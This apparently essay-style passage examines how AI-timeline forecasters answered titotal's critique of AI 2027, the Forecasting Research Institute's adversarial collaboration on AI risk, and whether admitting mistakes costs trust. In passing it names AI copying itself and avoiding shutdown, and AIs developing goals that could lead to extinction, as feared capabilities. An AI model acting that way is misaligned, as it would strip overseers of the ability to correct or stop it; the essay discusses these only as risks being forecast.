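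titotal got something wrong too. The second forecasting method began with a set of research tasks called RE-Bench, and he found that the code never used the curve that the forecasters had fitted to past scores on it. He called this the "most clear-cut falsehood" in their write-up, because he thought they hadn't disclosed the numbers they used instead. In fact the numbers were in a table he had overlooked. He marked the correction in his text, apologized, and kept the weaker complaint that the write-up was misleading. Lifland and Kokotajlo denied having misled anyone but added a clarifying sentence. They also "basically agree" that the RE-Bench section had no point, and they left it out of their next model.

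### What the forecasters kept

Lifland first replied in a comment less than five hours after the critique appeared. He thanked titotal, awarded him $500 for finding mistakes, and wrote that the criticisms weren't strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later edited the comment to say that they plausibly were.

The forecasters kept the superexponential curve after titotal went through their reasons for it one by one. One reason was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. titotal showed that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to delete the argument. In December, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that their thinking had been "underdeveloped", but they now thought they should have given the curve a probability higher than 45%.

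Their confidence in the claim rose after a critic had refuted some of the arguments for it, which looks suspicious, but they replaced the old arguments with a fuller one. They argued that an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because there is no longest task it can manage. No exponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time, so the growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

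titotal had already objected to the idea of infinite horizons, on the ground that an infinitely long task is one a person could finish only with infinite time. Lifland and Kokotajlo think that people use "time horizon" in two senses. Some mean how hard a task is in itself, and no AI could do tasks of unlimited difficulty. They themselves mean how long the task takes a person, and in that sense an AI needs only to manage whatever people can. A novice can see that the two sides are partly arguing about a definition, even without knowing whose definition is more useful.

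Lifland and Kokotajlo also still disagree with titotal about whether the forecast was worth publishing. titotal had drawn six curves that arguably fitted the data, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years or never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part and said it would have suited their own blog. But titotal objects most to people making life decisions on the basis of "shoddy toy models". Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that nobody can avoid guessing. They argue that because the benefits of law school come over decades, anyone deciding whether to go is guessing how soon AI will transform the economy, even if they never put a number on it.

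In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz calls titotal's critique "real engagement" and praises him for sharing his code and letting the forecasters respond to a draft. The two sides still disagreed substantially on the main question.

### Criticism or new evidence?

The forecasters addressed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small fixes of their own. These changes moved their median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered their estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

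Their later revisions had mixed causes. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland and Kokotajlo's personal forecasts back to 2018. These are forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI better than top experts at virtually everything. Later updates use other milestones, so the dates below aren't all comparable.

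- **July 2025:** Lifland moves his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He cites corrections to the model and "downlift", apparently a reference to evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down.
- **November 2025:** Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028 in April, now says "around 2030", because progress has been somewhat slower than in the scenario.
- **December 2025:** AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the old model. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the forecasters now expect less help from AI before that point.
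- **April 2026:** Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- **August 2026:** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, add forecasting methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. They say that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts, partly because people disagree so strongly about superexponential growth.
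- **November 2026:** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Criticism contributed to both the July change and the December model, and the August post accepts much of what titotal had said about the curve. Kokotajlo's change in November 2025 followed the evidence, as did the latest change, which went in the opposite direction. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

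The main reason for the latest change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That gives

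1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

as the factor by which AI is accelerating progress. The forecasters' own model had put the chance of such a speed by November 2026 at less than 4%, and they said plainly that it had been wrong.

The 80% figure is a guess, as METR acknowledges. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence, so a novice has to take that conclusion on trust.

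The November forecast rests on evidence that nobody had in 2025, so it doesn't show that titotal was wrong then, and the bugs he found were real. But he also wrote that he was confident a "software-only singularity", a runaway improvement driven by AI doing AI research, wouldn't happen. METR's estimate counts somewhat against that, so if he repeats the claim, it's worth checking what he says about the report.

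The forecasters have also graded themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the forecasters later raised to about 75%. An average like this can hide large differences between individual predictions. A critic quoted in a comment exchange on the blog Second Thoughts points out that the speedup AI was giving researchers was only 17% of what the forecasters had predicted by then. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Both points are relevant, and the critic could make his only because the forecasters had published the separate scores.

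Their conclusion that AGI might come soon and people should prepare for it has hardly changed. Almost any forecast they could have made would support that conclusion, so a novice learns more about their openness from the dates and probabilities.

### When both sides engage and still disagree

titotal and the forecasters had a few exchanges over several months. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged something much more intensive in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, describe how 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why.

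Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and the other two were experts on AI or its risks. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

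They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change among the concerned wasn't all due to the discussion. Six of them lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

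Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. In both groups, the median estimate was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

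To see why a good question closes so little of the gap, take an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give of a fairly informative one. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Her average expected forecast is still

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

She is open to evidence, but she will most likely end up slightly more worried. A sceptic who starts at 1% might have in mind an alarming event that would more than triple his forecast, to 3.4%. His forecast would still be far from hers.

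Most of the gap came from longer-term expectations. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%.

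The two groups' answers reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and had in mind the species that died out when humans arrived.

If people can argue in good faith for eight weeks and barely move, then lasting disagreement between two camps is almost no evidence that either is evading the other. This is only one small study of a single topic, though, and the concerned group put in less than half as many hours as the other group. Other research suggests that the result isn't limited to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had worked on a joint project with an opponent, about 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated.

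Later results from the same institute challenge the sceptics. In a separate tournament in 2022, it asked 169 superforecasters and experts to predict events. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both groups underestimated AI progress. On three tests of language models, experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI went on to reach, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports.

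Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in more recent forecasts, including his own. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, which is a separate prediction.

### Writing down what both sides accept

In November 2025 several *AI 2027* authors published a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose "AI as Normal Technology" had argued that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both groups agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AIs shouldn't control critical systems. They also wanted AI companies to be more transparent, and governments to be able to notice if a company was secretly using AI to make rapid advances in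 AI.

They even agreed that if AI able to do nearly everything people can do arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about how likely AI was to reach that level soon, and about how quickly new abilities would change the world outside the laboratory.

A text like this is unusually convenient for a novice because each side has approved the description of its own view, so the novice doesn't need to check a critic's version against the original. It also makes later repetition easier to judge. If one author again accused the others of holding a view they had jointly disowned, that would clearly count against that author.

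### Does admitting a mistake cost trust?

Experiments suggest that people overestimate how much they would lose by answering critics, which may be why they avoid it. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers about how they judge scientists. All three groups cared more about how a scientist pursued knowledge and responded to replication evidence than about whether the original result was true. Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues (2021) found that researchers who criticized their own work and said they intended to reform their methods gained public trust.

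But survey participants have no stake in the scientist's conclusion, and they learn about the admission from a fair summary. The AI Futures Project got a harsher reception when it published its new model. The *Guardian*'s headline was that a leading expert "delays timeline" for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and *Inc* said he had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his mind. The AI Futures Project complained that such reports compared the old modal year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was, and that some implied a confidence about 2027 that the authors never had.

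Whether a revision harms a source's reputation seems to depend on how much of the exchange people see. Someone who reads the exchange will probably trust the source more, while someone who sees only a headline may conclude that the source was wrong and is backing down. People also tend to believe the claim itself less, as in the experiment in which belief in a finding dropped by almost half when its authors acknowledged contrary evidence.

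### How to fake it

If openness earns trust, a dishonest source will want to look open. She could thank her critics warmly and concede a few typos, but leave the main objection unanswered. She could offer prizes for criticism and choose which criticisms count. Or she could admit a serious mistake on a page few people read and keep repeating the original claim in her talks.

A novice can make it harder for a source to fake responsiveness by checking how much a concession weakens the source's case. Correcting an incidental date doesn't weaken it, so reliable and unreliable sources will both do it. Lifland and Kokotajlo's corrections nearly doubled the time from publication to their median date, in a forecast whose main selling point was its urgency. A source who was only pretending to respond to critics would be much less likely to make such a correction.

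Where the correction appears also matters. The forecasters edited their write-up, marked the changes, and added a note to the *AI 2027* website saying that their medians had been later than 2027. They were less prompt, though. Lifland apologized for quietly putting an updated model online before announcing it, and the full reply to titotal took six months. Many people who read the scenario in its first weeks have presumably never seen either.

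A novice can check whether a source has really accepted a criticism by coming back later to see if the source builds on the corrected claim. This check takes the longest, but it is the hardest to fake. In this case, the forecasters' next model had no RE-Bench section, and by August 2026 they were telling their own readers that the curve they had defended was strongly disputed.
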